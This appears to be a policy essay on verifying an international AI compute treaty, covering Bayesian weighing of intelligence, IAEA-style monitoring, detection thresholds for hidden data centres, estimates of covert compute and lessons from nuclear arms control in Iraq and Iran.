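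Deception is harder to handle because analysts can use it to explain almost anything, but they can assign it a probability. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Iraq would build a fake wall at a real weapons site, and a 50 percent chance that an innocent site would have a real wall there. Seeing the wall should then have cut the odds that the site was a weapons site to a fifth of their previous value, so analysts could allow for deception and still treat the image as evidence against Curveball.

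A state might also plant evidence. It could feed a false story to an agent to find out how other countries collect intelligence, or to embarrass them by leading them to inspect an empty mill. A hostile third country could do the same to damage the treaty. It helps to check a report against an image taken before the source came forward, because a deceiver would have had to prepare the site before the image was taken.

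### Probability and confidence

American analysts have to express probability in one of seven bands. They can choose between two sets of terms, one of which uses "likely" where the other uses "probable". The table shows one set, applied to the mill.

| Term | Probability | Evidence about the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | None |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Images, or images and missing chips |
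| Unlikely | 20–45% | All three, prompted electrician |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | All three, independent electrician |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

Doubt about one person's independence is therefore enough to change the finding from "likely" to "unlikely". A policymaker who saw only the finding would not know this.

For that reason, analysts can also give a confidence level, which describes how well the evidence supports the judgement. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts might write that the mill is likely to contain an undeclared AI data centre. In a separate sentence, they would write that their confidence is low because the finding depends on one untested source, and that the judgement would change to "unlikely" if someone had prompted the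 source.

The separation hasn't worked well in practice. NIU (2024), which the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 and the government released five years later, criticises the standards for never defining the confidence levels. Agencies mostly agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on how to choose between them, and many products seemed to use "moderate" by default. The 2002 assessment of Iraq also contained unexplained confidence levels.

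NIU also doubts that probability and confidence can be fully separated, since the quality of the evidence affects both. It says that calling an invasion almost certain and then expressing low confidence in that judgement is nonsensical. Giving a range would avoid some of this confusion. A policymaker learns more about the mill from "between 37 and 87 percent, assuming an independent source" than from "likely, with low confidence", although the range may look more scientific than the guesses behind it.

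### How the IAEA judges a whole country

The IAEA has long experience of combining evidence for a treaty. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of its tools and looks for equivalents that could work for AI. About once a year, the IAEA reaches a conclusion about each country's nuclear programme as a whole, using three kinds of information:

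- reports that the country has to submit or volunteers
- findings from the IAEA's own work, mainly inspections
- other information, including open sources, IAEA databases and what governments tell it about other countries, which has sometimes led to disputes

The IAEA compares a country's declarations with inspection findings and public sources. For example, a nuclear plant submits an itemised list of its material, and inspectors compare the list with what they find there. Analysts then check whether scientific papers, trade data and news reports fit the programme the country has declared.

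Estimates for a whole country can reveal a mismatch that no single site would show. Suppose a country declares data centres with 200,000 H100e, and inspectors confirm the number at every site. If its imports, electricity use and hiring all suggest a total of about 300,000, it may have a hidden site even though its declarations for the other sites are accurate. Monitors would then know to search for it but would not know where to look.

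An AI agency could copy this method of comparison, but it would need to work faster, because four 90-day training runs could fit between two annual reviews. The IAEA has a voluntary scheme for countries to report additional information monthly or quarterly, and a similar one could help with AI. Krawec suggests that AI companies could start by volunteering more information about incidents and outside audits.

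A list of the hardware at each data centre would be the closest equivalent to a nuclear inventory. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve at present, because it would require a central body with the power to demand the lists. Companies would probably also insist that the body keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA does with countries' declarations.

The three kinds of information may also be less independent for AI than they look. Epoch AI's database of data centres relies partly on company announcements. If a company announces a 500 MW site and its government then declares 500 MW, the database may agree with the declaration only because both figures came from the company. Estimating the site's power capacity from its cooling equipment would be a better check.

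### Pooling public data on AI

Krawec's most practical proposal is an AI version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System. Twice a day, that system searches for nuclear keywords and collects news, scientific papers, government publications, company announcements and social media posts. It labels each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI model predicts how relevant the item is. Analysts then confirm or reject the item and correct its labels. This takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day.

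The AI version would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures and chip shipping records, labelled by country, company, model and hardware. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or AI company. It would also be public, unlike the IAEA's system. Krawec separately proposes an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. The initiative could develop common standards and encourage American and Chinese experts to work together.

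Much of the material already exists in separate collections. Epoch AI publishes data on chips and data centres, the Federation of American Scientists tracks large sites by satellite, and C4ADS searches trade records. Linking the mill to the missing chips currently requires searching each collection separately. A shared database could match the dealer's address with the building automatically.

Pooling evidence can't add information that none of the collections contain. Epoch AI, as quoted by 404 Media, expects some data centres to be so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether combining methods could extend detection to much smaller clusters or whether no combination would work below a certain size.

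A public database would also help a state that wanted to cheat, since it would show which sites outsiders had noticed and which signs had given them away. It could influence human sources too, because an informant could read about a suspicious site online and sell the story to an intelligence service. The database could reduce that risk by recording when each detail first became public. An electrician who described a site's guard post before anyone had published a picture of it would deserve more weight than one who described it a week after the picture appeared.

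## How accurate monitoring has to be

No monitoring system could find every hidden data centre or rule out every mill that might be mistaken for one. Before signing a treaty, a government has to decide how large a violation it must be able to detect, how quickly, and how much uncertainty it will accept. Nuclear negotiators have faced the same choices since the 1950s.

### Effective verification

American officials call their usual standard "effective verification". Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, explained it in 1988 to senators considering a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant Soviet violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Smaller violations could go undetected without making the treaty a failure.

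The IAEA has quantified a similar idea. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda (2026) written with James McKeon, describes the agency's main task as detecting in good time that a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state might need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time allowed depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which is about a week for plutonium metal but up to a year for low-enriched uranium, because it needs further enrichment.

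| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These numbers are conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics think a skilled state could manage with much less. The IAEA also accepts that inspectors may fail to detect missing material. When they decide how many items to measure, a "high" chance of detecting a missing significant quantity means 90 percent, and a "low" chance means 20 percent.

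Panda also warns that people working on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance. A training limit would probably need both, since declared data centres resemble civilian nuclear plants, but rival states would also have to search for each other's hidden ones.

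### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work. They failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

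A hypothetical example shows why seismologists could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose Soviet territory had 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose among the 50 at random. Three inspections would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Better instruments could reduce the number of ambiguous tremors, but whether 28 or 55 percent was enough depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much foreign access Moscow would accept. Washington had asked for about 20 inspections a few years earlier.

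Opponents of the ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, the method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what would happen if it failed. Daley expects the same fight over a compute threshold, with some objections revealing real defects and others attempting to defeat the treaty by setting impossible engineering requirements.

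### How much hidden computing matters

The closest equivalent to a significant quantity is the number of chips that could reach the limit in a run of ordinary length. A 90-day run would need about 32,000 H100s to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and about 320 to reach the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, whereas a bomb will need about as much plutonium in ten years as it does today. The next table shows how many H100s a covert project would need to train, in 90 days, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. It uses the two rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, threefold and sixfold a year.

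| Years after the treaty began | Threefold progress | Sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

*How to Catch a GPU* estimated that monitors could find most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100e. If training methods improve threefold a year, the significant quantity would fall below that level after about a year. If they improve sixfold a year, it would take about eight months. The table assumes that the covert project learns the better methods, which is likely if researchers keep publishing them. A treaty that also slowed research would give monitors more time.

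### How early is early enough

If an AI treaty copied the IAEA's reasoning, monitors would have as long as a training run takes, or about 90 days. A larger cluster would shorten this, to about a month for a 10^26 run on 100,000 H100s. Monitors also need time to confirm a suspicion, ask for an explanation and get inspectors into the site. If that took 45 days, they would have to notice a 90-day run within its first 45. Epoch AI's observations of Meta's New Albany site, up to 105 days apart, would be too infrequent.

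Yearly detection rates can be misleading when a training run lasts only a few months. A system with a 70 percent chance of finding a covert project within a year has only a 26 percent chance of finding it within 90 days, if the chance of detection is the same each day. A yearly rate of 20 percent becomes 5 percent over 90 days. To have a 70 percent chance of catching a 90-day run before it ended, monitors would need a yearly rate of about 99 percent.

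Monitors have a better chance of detecting the project during the months of preparation than during the training run. If preparation took a year and left as many traces as the run, the system with the 70 percent yearly detection rate would have a 78 percent chance of finding the project before the run finished. But the treaty would have to make the hidden cluster a violation in itself, as MIRI's draft does. Otherwise the state could admit to owning the chips and say that it had not trained anything yet.

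Monitors may detect the use of restricted chips only after a model has been trained and published. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* describes a November 2026 study by the research group Unemployment Labs of six models published by four Chinese companies. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the type of chip that generated them. Some of this pattern survives training. In all six models, it matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need American approval for export to China. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The group estimated that five training runs had needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total (range 7,000 to 22,000).

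That is good evidence about who had access to the chips, although it doesn't show where they were. But it came after the companies had trained and released the models, and the method wouldn't work on a model that a state didn't release. Daley argues that a treaty system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a violation only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### Detection and punishment

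Verification can also prevent cheating by making it a bad bet. Suppose that a state would gain a certain benefit from a covert project and would suffer a penalty if others found it. If they found it in time, the state would lose the benefit as well. Cheating is then a losing bet when:

detection probability > benefit / (benefit + penalty)

If others found the project too late, the state would keep the model and suffer only the penalty. The condition becomes:

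detection probability > benefit / penalty

| Penalty compared with the benefit | Detection probability needed, if in time | If too late |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% | Impossible to deter |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Four times as large | 20% | 25% |
| Nine times as large | 10% | 11% |

Early detection matters most when penalties are weak. If the penalty is severe, even a system that misses most violations could deter a state, provided its leaders believe others would impose the penalty. Plan A, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on a severe penalty called "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its newest data centres where the other could destroy them. A government caught cheating would risk losing far more computing power than it had hidden.

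The model fails if leaders expect the benefit to be almost unlimited. A government that thought the first superintelligence would give it permanent dominance might accept a 90 percent chance of being caught. Daley admits that a limited monitoring deal is most plausible when neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. Leaders also act on their own estimate of the detection probability, and a rival's intelligence service has good reasons not to tell them the true one.

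### Twenty innocent sites

Monitors would be more likely to detect a hidden cluster if they treated every large cooling plant as suspicious, but they would also accuse many innocent owners. Suppose they watch 2,000 sites, one of which hides a cluster, and they have a 90 percent chance of flagging that site. If they also wrongly flag 1 percent of the innocent sites, they will flag about 20 of them, and each flagged site will have only about a 4 percent chance of hiding the cluster.

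The number of inspections then matters as much as it did in 1963. Inspectors who visited seven randomly chosen flagged sites a year would have about a 30 percent chance of visiting the hidden cluster, compared with about 13 percent if they visited three.

A second test would help much more than a few extra inspections. If thermal images ruled out 90 percent of the innocent sites and kept 90 percent of the guilty ones, about two innocent sites would remain on the list. Inspectors could then visit every site left and would have an 81 percent chance of finding the cluster. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes.

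Lower limits lead to more false alarms because monitors have to check more buildings. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, so a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 100 to 300 of them. If monitors repeated the search every month and made new mistakes each time, they would raise 1,200 to 3,600 false alarms a year. Every inspection reveals some of the host country's secrets, and a government that has accepted dozens of inspections prompted by false alarms will find it easier to refuse a justified one.

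### What two quiet years show

Finding no sign of a covert project is reassuring only if monitors would probably have detected one that existed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has such a project. The next table uses Bayes' rule to update that estimate after years in which monitors find nothing.

| Quiet years | 70% yearly chance of detection | 20% yearly chance of detection |
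|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.5% |

With the better system, two years without a detection reduce the probability from 10 percent to about 1 percent. The same reduction would take 11 years with the worse system, longer than many arms control agreements last.

The table is too optimistic because it treats each year as an independent chance to detect a covert project. A project that stayed hidden in its first year is probably well hidden, and so harder to detect in later years. If 70 percent of covert projects would come to light in the first year and the other 30 percent never would, the probability that one exists would stop falling at about 3 percent, however many years passed without a detection.

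The rival could also start cheating later. If an honest state had a 2 percent chance of starting a covert project each year, the better system would keep the long-run probability of cheating at around 1 percent, while the worse one would leave it at around 8 percent. A government with weak monitoring would therefore be almost as worried after 20 years without detecting any cheating as on the day it signed.

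### The AI Futures Project's estimate

Plan A contains the most detailed public estimate of how much AI computing power a state could hide. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to track almost all AI chips and keep them in data centres that both can audit. Plan A estimates that China could still divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence (80 percent interval), with a median of 1.5 million H100e. The estimate assumes that both sides act competently.

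According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, monitors can find about 98.5 percent of all chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and monitors trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. As a worst case, the plan assumes that a rival has hidden the remaining 1.5 percent and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

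*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* cites an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If these chips are about as fast as H100s on average, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The median would be enough for a single 90-day training run of nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The AI Futures Project still thinks its plan would probably survive this, because a covert project would be slow. According to a comment on *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, written on the team's behalf, a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

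If the same relationship holds for a 30-fold cut, the covert project would need about 14 years to make the progress that the leading companies would have made in one. This fits Astral Codex Ten's statement that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. But Larsen's interval implies a range of 6 to 22 years. If it took 6 years, a project that began in 2029 would finish in 2035, five years before 2040, the plan's expected date for being ready for superintelligence.

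The 1.5 million figure covers only what China could divert and does not account for the chance that monitors find the project later. The team expects that chance to be high and to rise over time. A covert project would struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would check what people ask them to do. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and new ways of inspecting data centres without exposing their secrets have made governments very confident that no covert project exists. The team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that such a project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, though much of that confidence depends on technology that does not work yet.

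### Objections to the estimate

Some readers think the model gives too little weight to a breakthrough. One asks what would happen if the covert project rushed to develop an AI built more like a brain. By some estimates the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, so 1.5 million chips could be plenty for anyone who knew how to use them that efficiently. The team replies that sudden improvements like this, made with far less computing power than the leaders use, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the team sees no reason why Plan A would make success more likely. This is a reasonable argument about the average case, but a treaty meant to last a decade also has to account for rare events.

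The plan would also make nearly all AI research public, so a covert project could use other people's discoveries. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by steering companies towards progress that comes from using more chips, which a covert project can't copy. On the other hand, many AI chips may fail after about five years of heavy use. A project that needed 14 years would have to keep smuggling in new ones, and each delivery would be another chance to catch it.

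Chip smuggling provides a rough check on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 percent of the world's stock, more than twice the 1.4 percent at the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. A lower share is plausible under Plan A, which would track chips far more strictly than export controls do. But an estimate of at most 1.4 percent relies heavily on assuming that America carries out the plan well.

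Operators may be able to evade limits more by misreporting what their chips do than by hiding sites. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) studies how companies could prove that they had moved computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen, who also helped write the plan, argue that basic auditing would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If a 6 percent error applied to all of the 200 million chips, operators could misreport the work of 12 million, eight times the median estimate for a covert project.

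### Can a treaty tolerate small leaks?

The AI Futures Project designed its plan to survive a rival with 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty requires states to declare any cluster above 16 H100s, a number nearly 100,000 times smaller. The two aren't directly comparable, because MIRI's number is a threshold for declaring clusters, not an estimate of how many chips it would take to take over the world. Still, MIRI plainly wants to leave a covert project as little compute as possible.

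The disagreement comes partly from how the two treaties would affect AI development outside a covert project. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving, so a covert project has to overtake it with a small fraction of the computing power. Under a long halt, legal AI stops improving, and a covert project with even 100,000 chips could slowly pull ahead. One advantage of a halt is that the world would not have large stocks of AI chips and robots, so a state with a secret superintelligence might have to build factories before it could use its lead, and other states would probably notice.

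For people who think a small project could be decisive, almost no error rate is acceptable. Panda's warning about worst-case planning applies to them, because governments find it harder to dismiss the worst scenarios when a technology is more dangerous. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never stopped influencing American strategy. Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can push a government into costly measures. Good verification helps by ruling out some of the feared scenarios.

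In the late 1950s, some American estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Fear of this "missile gap" helped drive an American build-up. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The photographs could not prove that there were no others, but they made it very hard to believe that there were hundreds.

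An AI treaty could produce a mistaken fear like the missile gap. If the United States could not rule out 2.8 million H100e of hidden Chinese compute, and believed that a single breakthrough could make that compute decisive, it might start its own covert project even though China had hidden nothing. Better monitoring would reduce that fear, though demanding certainty could make it worse. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand even more intrusive checks.

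In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development could become no harder than problems that have been managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations include ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete verification system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will.

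The AI Futures Project's estimates support tolerating some leakage. Its team puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens before a covert project could succeed at about 50 percent, and the chance that a covert project succeeds undetected at 10 percent. If that is roughly right, a standard strict enough to drive one side out of the treaty would probably do more harm than the leakage it prevented. Still, 10 percent is a high risk for something that might be irreversible, and a senator applying Nitze's test could reasonably vote against a treaty that left the risk at that level.

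## Using secret evidence in a treaty

Senators and foreign ministers can judge only the evidence they see, and some of the best evidence of a violation may be secret. Suppose the intelligence service in the earlier example now thinks the old textile mill probably hides an AI cluster. Its government needs other states to support an inspection or sanctions, but sharing the evidence could expose the electrician who supplied it.

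### What proof gives away

Small details can identify a source. If the government announced that soldiers at the mill guard a door with AI servers behind it, the mill's security officers would ask who had been through that door. Quoting a phone call reveals which line is tapped. Publishing a satellite image reveals how sharp the satellite's pictures are, as President Trump's photograph of the Iranian launch site did. An accuser that exposes a source also loses whatever that source would have reported next.

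Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods, which weakens their case. In the example, the public images and trade records alone gave a 20 percent probability that the mill hides a cluster, and the electrician's evidence raised it to 66 percent. The table uses invented likelihood ratios for the two summaries to show what a neutral government might believe.

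| What the neutral government receives | Probability of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 20% |
| Also a summary from an accuser it half trusts (× 2) | 33% |
| Also a summary from an accuser it mostly trusts (× 4) | 49% |
| Also the full report, from an independent electrician (× 8) | 66% |

### Ways to make the case

A private warning reveals the least, because only the accused state hears it. It may also protect the treaty. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules by showing how many states cheat and how dangerous the cheating is. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively.

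The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington takes such discretion too far. It says American officials avoid calling out violations to protect the negotiating process, and keep observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. Quiet talks about an AI cluster could also give the accused state time to finish a 90-day training run or move the chips. The planned US-China hotline for AI incidents could carry such talks, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), it comes without verification or enforcement.

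A summary that leaves out its sources can be shared with more people, but they have to trust the accuser. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, citing an informant, code-named Curveball, whom he did not identify. Most of the audience could not find out how little the Americans had checked the informant's story.

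The accuser can also look for public evidence of what its secret evidence shows. Commercial satellite images helped to establish the purpose of Natanz after exiles had named the site, and a government could buy thermal images of the mill or suggest that a research group examine it. This fails if the site leaves no public trace. It can also mislead other governments, which may treat the research group's suspicion and the intelligence service's as independent when both came from the same tip.

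Sharing the evidence with an inspectorate is a compromise between keeping it secret and publishing it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates complement each other, because intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA as it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the sharing states gained some leverage over the IAEA, since they could choose which suspicions to pass on.

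Finally, a challenge inspection can replace the secret evidence. If inspectors find 32,000 chips in the mill, the accuser no longer needs the electrician's account. The accuser only has to show enough evidence to justify the inspection.

### Treaty clauses on satellites and concealment

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one limiting missile defences and the other limiting missile launchers. In both, they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, chiefly satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment. This allowed each side to collect evidence lawfully without entering the other's territory.

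Non-interference clauses and bans on concealment are rare in treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Its 2026 count found 10 non-interference clauses and 7 bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The count seems to miss at least one multilateral example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original parties and contains both kinds of clause. A worldwide AI treaty with these clauses would still be very unusual.

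MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes both clauses, in language close to that of 1972, but it counts cyber operations as national technical means. Unlike a satellite, a hacker who broke into a data centre's systems could copy the model. Read literally, the draft might even prohibit a state from shutting out a hacker who was checking its compliance. The draft protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, but states disagree about how international law applies to spying.

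The ban on concealment would also need careful drafting. The 1972 agreements did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so an ordinary roof was not a violation. A ban covering data centres would similarly have to allow roofs and encrypted traffic, since honest operators use both. A ban on piping waste heat into rivers would make hidden sites easier to find, but some operators may want to use rivers for cooling simply to save money.

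The draft has separate protections for human sources, which apply to anyone who, in good faith, gives the treaty's agency or another party credible information about a violation. It bans retaliation and requires states to offer asylum. As written, this could cover the electrician, although the mill's government would probably call the disclosure espionage. An intelligence service would be unwise to trust that promise enough to reveal a source's name.

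### Intelligence on Iran

The IAEA's investigation of Iran shows how an inspectorate can check secret evidence. In 2005 the agency learned of documents from a member state, amounting to over a thousand pages, that described Iranian work on uranium, high explosives and a missile warhead. In its report on the investigation, the IAEA (2011) described several ways in which it had tested them:

- It met the member state several times to ask about the underlying sources and the forensic tests on the documents.
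- It compared them with information from more than ten member states, including financial and travel records.
- It used satellite images, publications and its own inspections.
- It interviewed people involved, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.

The agency judged the information credible overall because the sources agreed on technical details, people and dates. It had shown Iran some of the material in 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries.

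The checks were much better than those on Curveball, because the agency had its own interviews and findings. But agreement among more than ten states is weaker evidence if some of them got their information from each other, and outsiders could not tell whether they had.

Other governments objected to the whole approach. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) reports that Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven", and that Moscow worried bad information could serve as a pretext for American interference. Iran's ambassador said that Western countries wanted unrestricted access to developing countries' security secrets. That autumn, officials from a country critical of Iran's programme leaked a document with weapons calculations to the Associated Press, apparently to strengthen the case against Iran. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably seen it already.

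Hibbs also writes that a state may degrade a photograph before handing it over, to hide what its satellites can do, which makes the picture harder to authenticate. Whether the IAEA accepts intelligence depends heavily on its director general's judgement. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, and in 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, accepted the intelligence on Iran.

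The dispute became far worse in June 2025, when the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Okaz's *إيران*, a Saudi press report, quotes an Iranian lawmaker who asked why the agency listened to Israel, which has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accused the agency's head of giving Iranian reports to Israel. Iran's supporters had published documents to back such claims, but according to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, these did not appear to contain concrete evidence.

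In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, as Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026) reports. Inspectors still could not locate about 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to El Comercio's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad*. Iran's nuclear chief has since said that the agency can't demand inspections of threatened or attacked sites unless it condemns the attacks, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*.

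An AI inspectorate could face the same problem. MIRI's draft allows states to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. A government that let inspectors into a data centre would have to consider that the inspectors' notes might help someone target the data centre.

### Spying through inspections in Iraq

Iraq had a better-founded complaint. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. At the time, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him.

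The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed involved these places. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

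Refusing an inspection is strong evidence of guilt only if innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90 percent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 10 percent of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by nine. If an innocent state would refuse 60 percent of the time because it feared spying, a refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The United States made Iraq's refusals much less informative by using inspections for spying.

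The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and none returned until November 2002. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is hard to establish because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

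### How much openness a deal can bear

For Coe and Vaynman, Iraq is one example of a trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented many arms control deals. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating a bad bet. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. A simplified version of the condition that makes cheating a bad bet, which ignores the discount on future payoffs, is:

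(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it does not succeed. S is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected net gain.

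Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If a covert project has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need a detection probability of at least 33 percent. If better training methods raise the chance of success to 20 percent, they need 88 percent. An AI treaty could therefore need more monitoring every year to deter the same project.

If a state's own satellites and spies can detect violations well enough, it needs no access to the other side's territory and the trade-off disappears. This helps explain why the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because factories making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making military ones. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

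When satellites aren't enough, negotiators have to find a form of access that reveals little beyond whether the other side is complying. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under the final 1987 treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A sensor at the gate could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

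A power meter at a data centre that reported only "training" or "not training" could be a similar compromise. But one data centre may hold company secrets, customers' data and military work. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit.

### Daley's argument and the case for more optimism

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that AI makes this trade-off unstable. To check a declared run, monitors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this, monitors could work out how quickly the state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Analysts who combined even brief compliance reports with records of power use and hiring could learn when a laboratory runs its experiments.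 A state also has to assume that its rival will keep the data and study it later with better AI.

Such worries feed the cycle of restricted access, doubt and new demands described earlier. Better analysis can speed up this cycle by making every piece of data more revealing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI reduces both the access that monitors need and the access that a state can safely give. Daley doesn't measure which effect is larger, and so identifies a serious risk without showing that better monitoring usually makes agreement harder.

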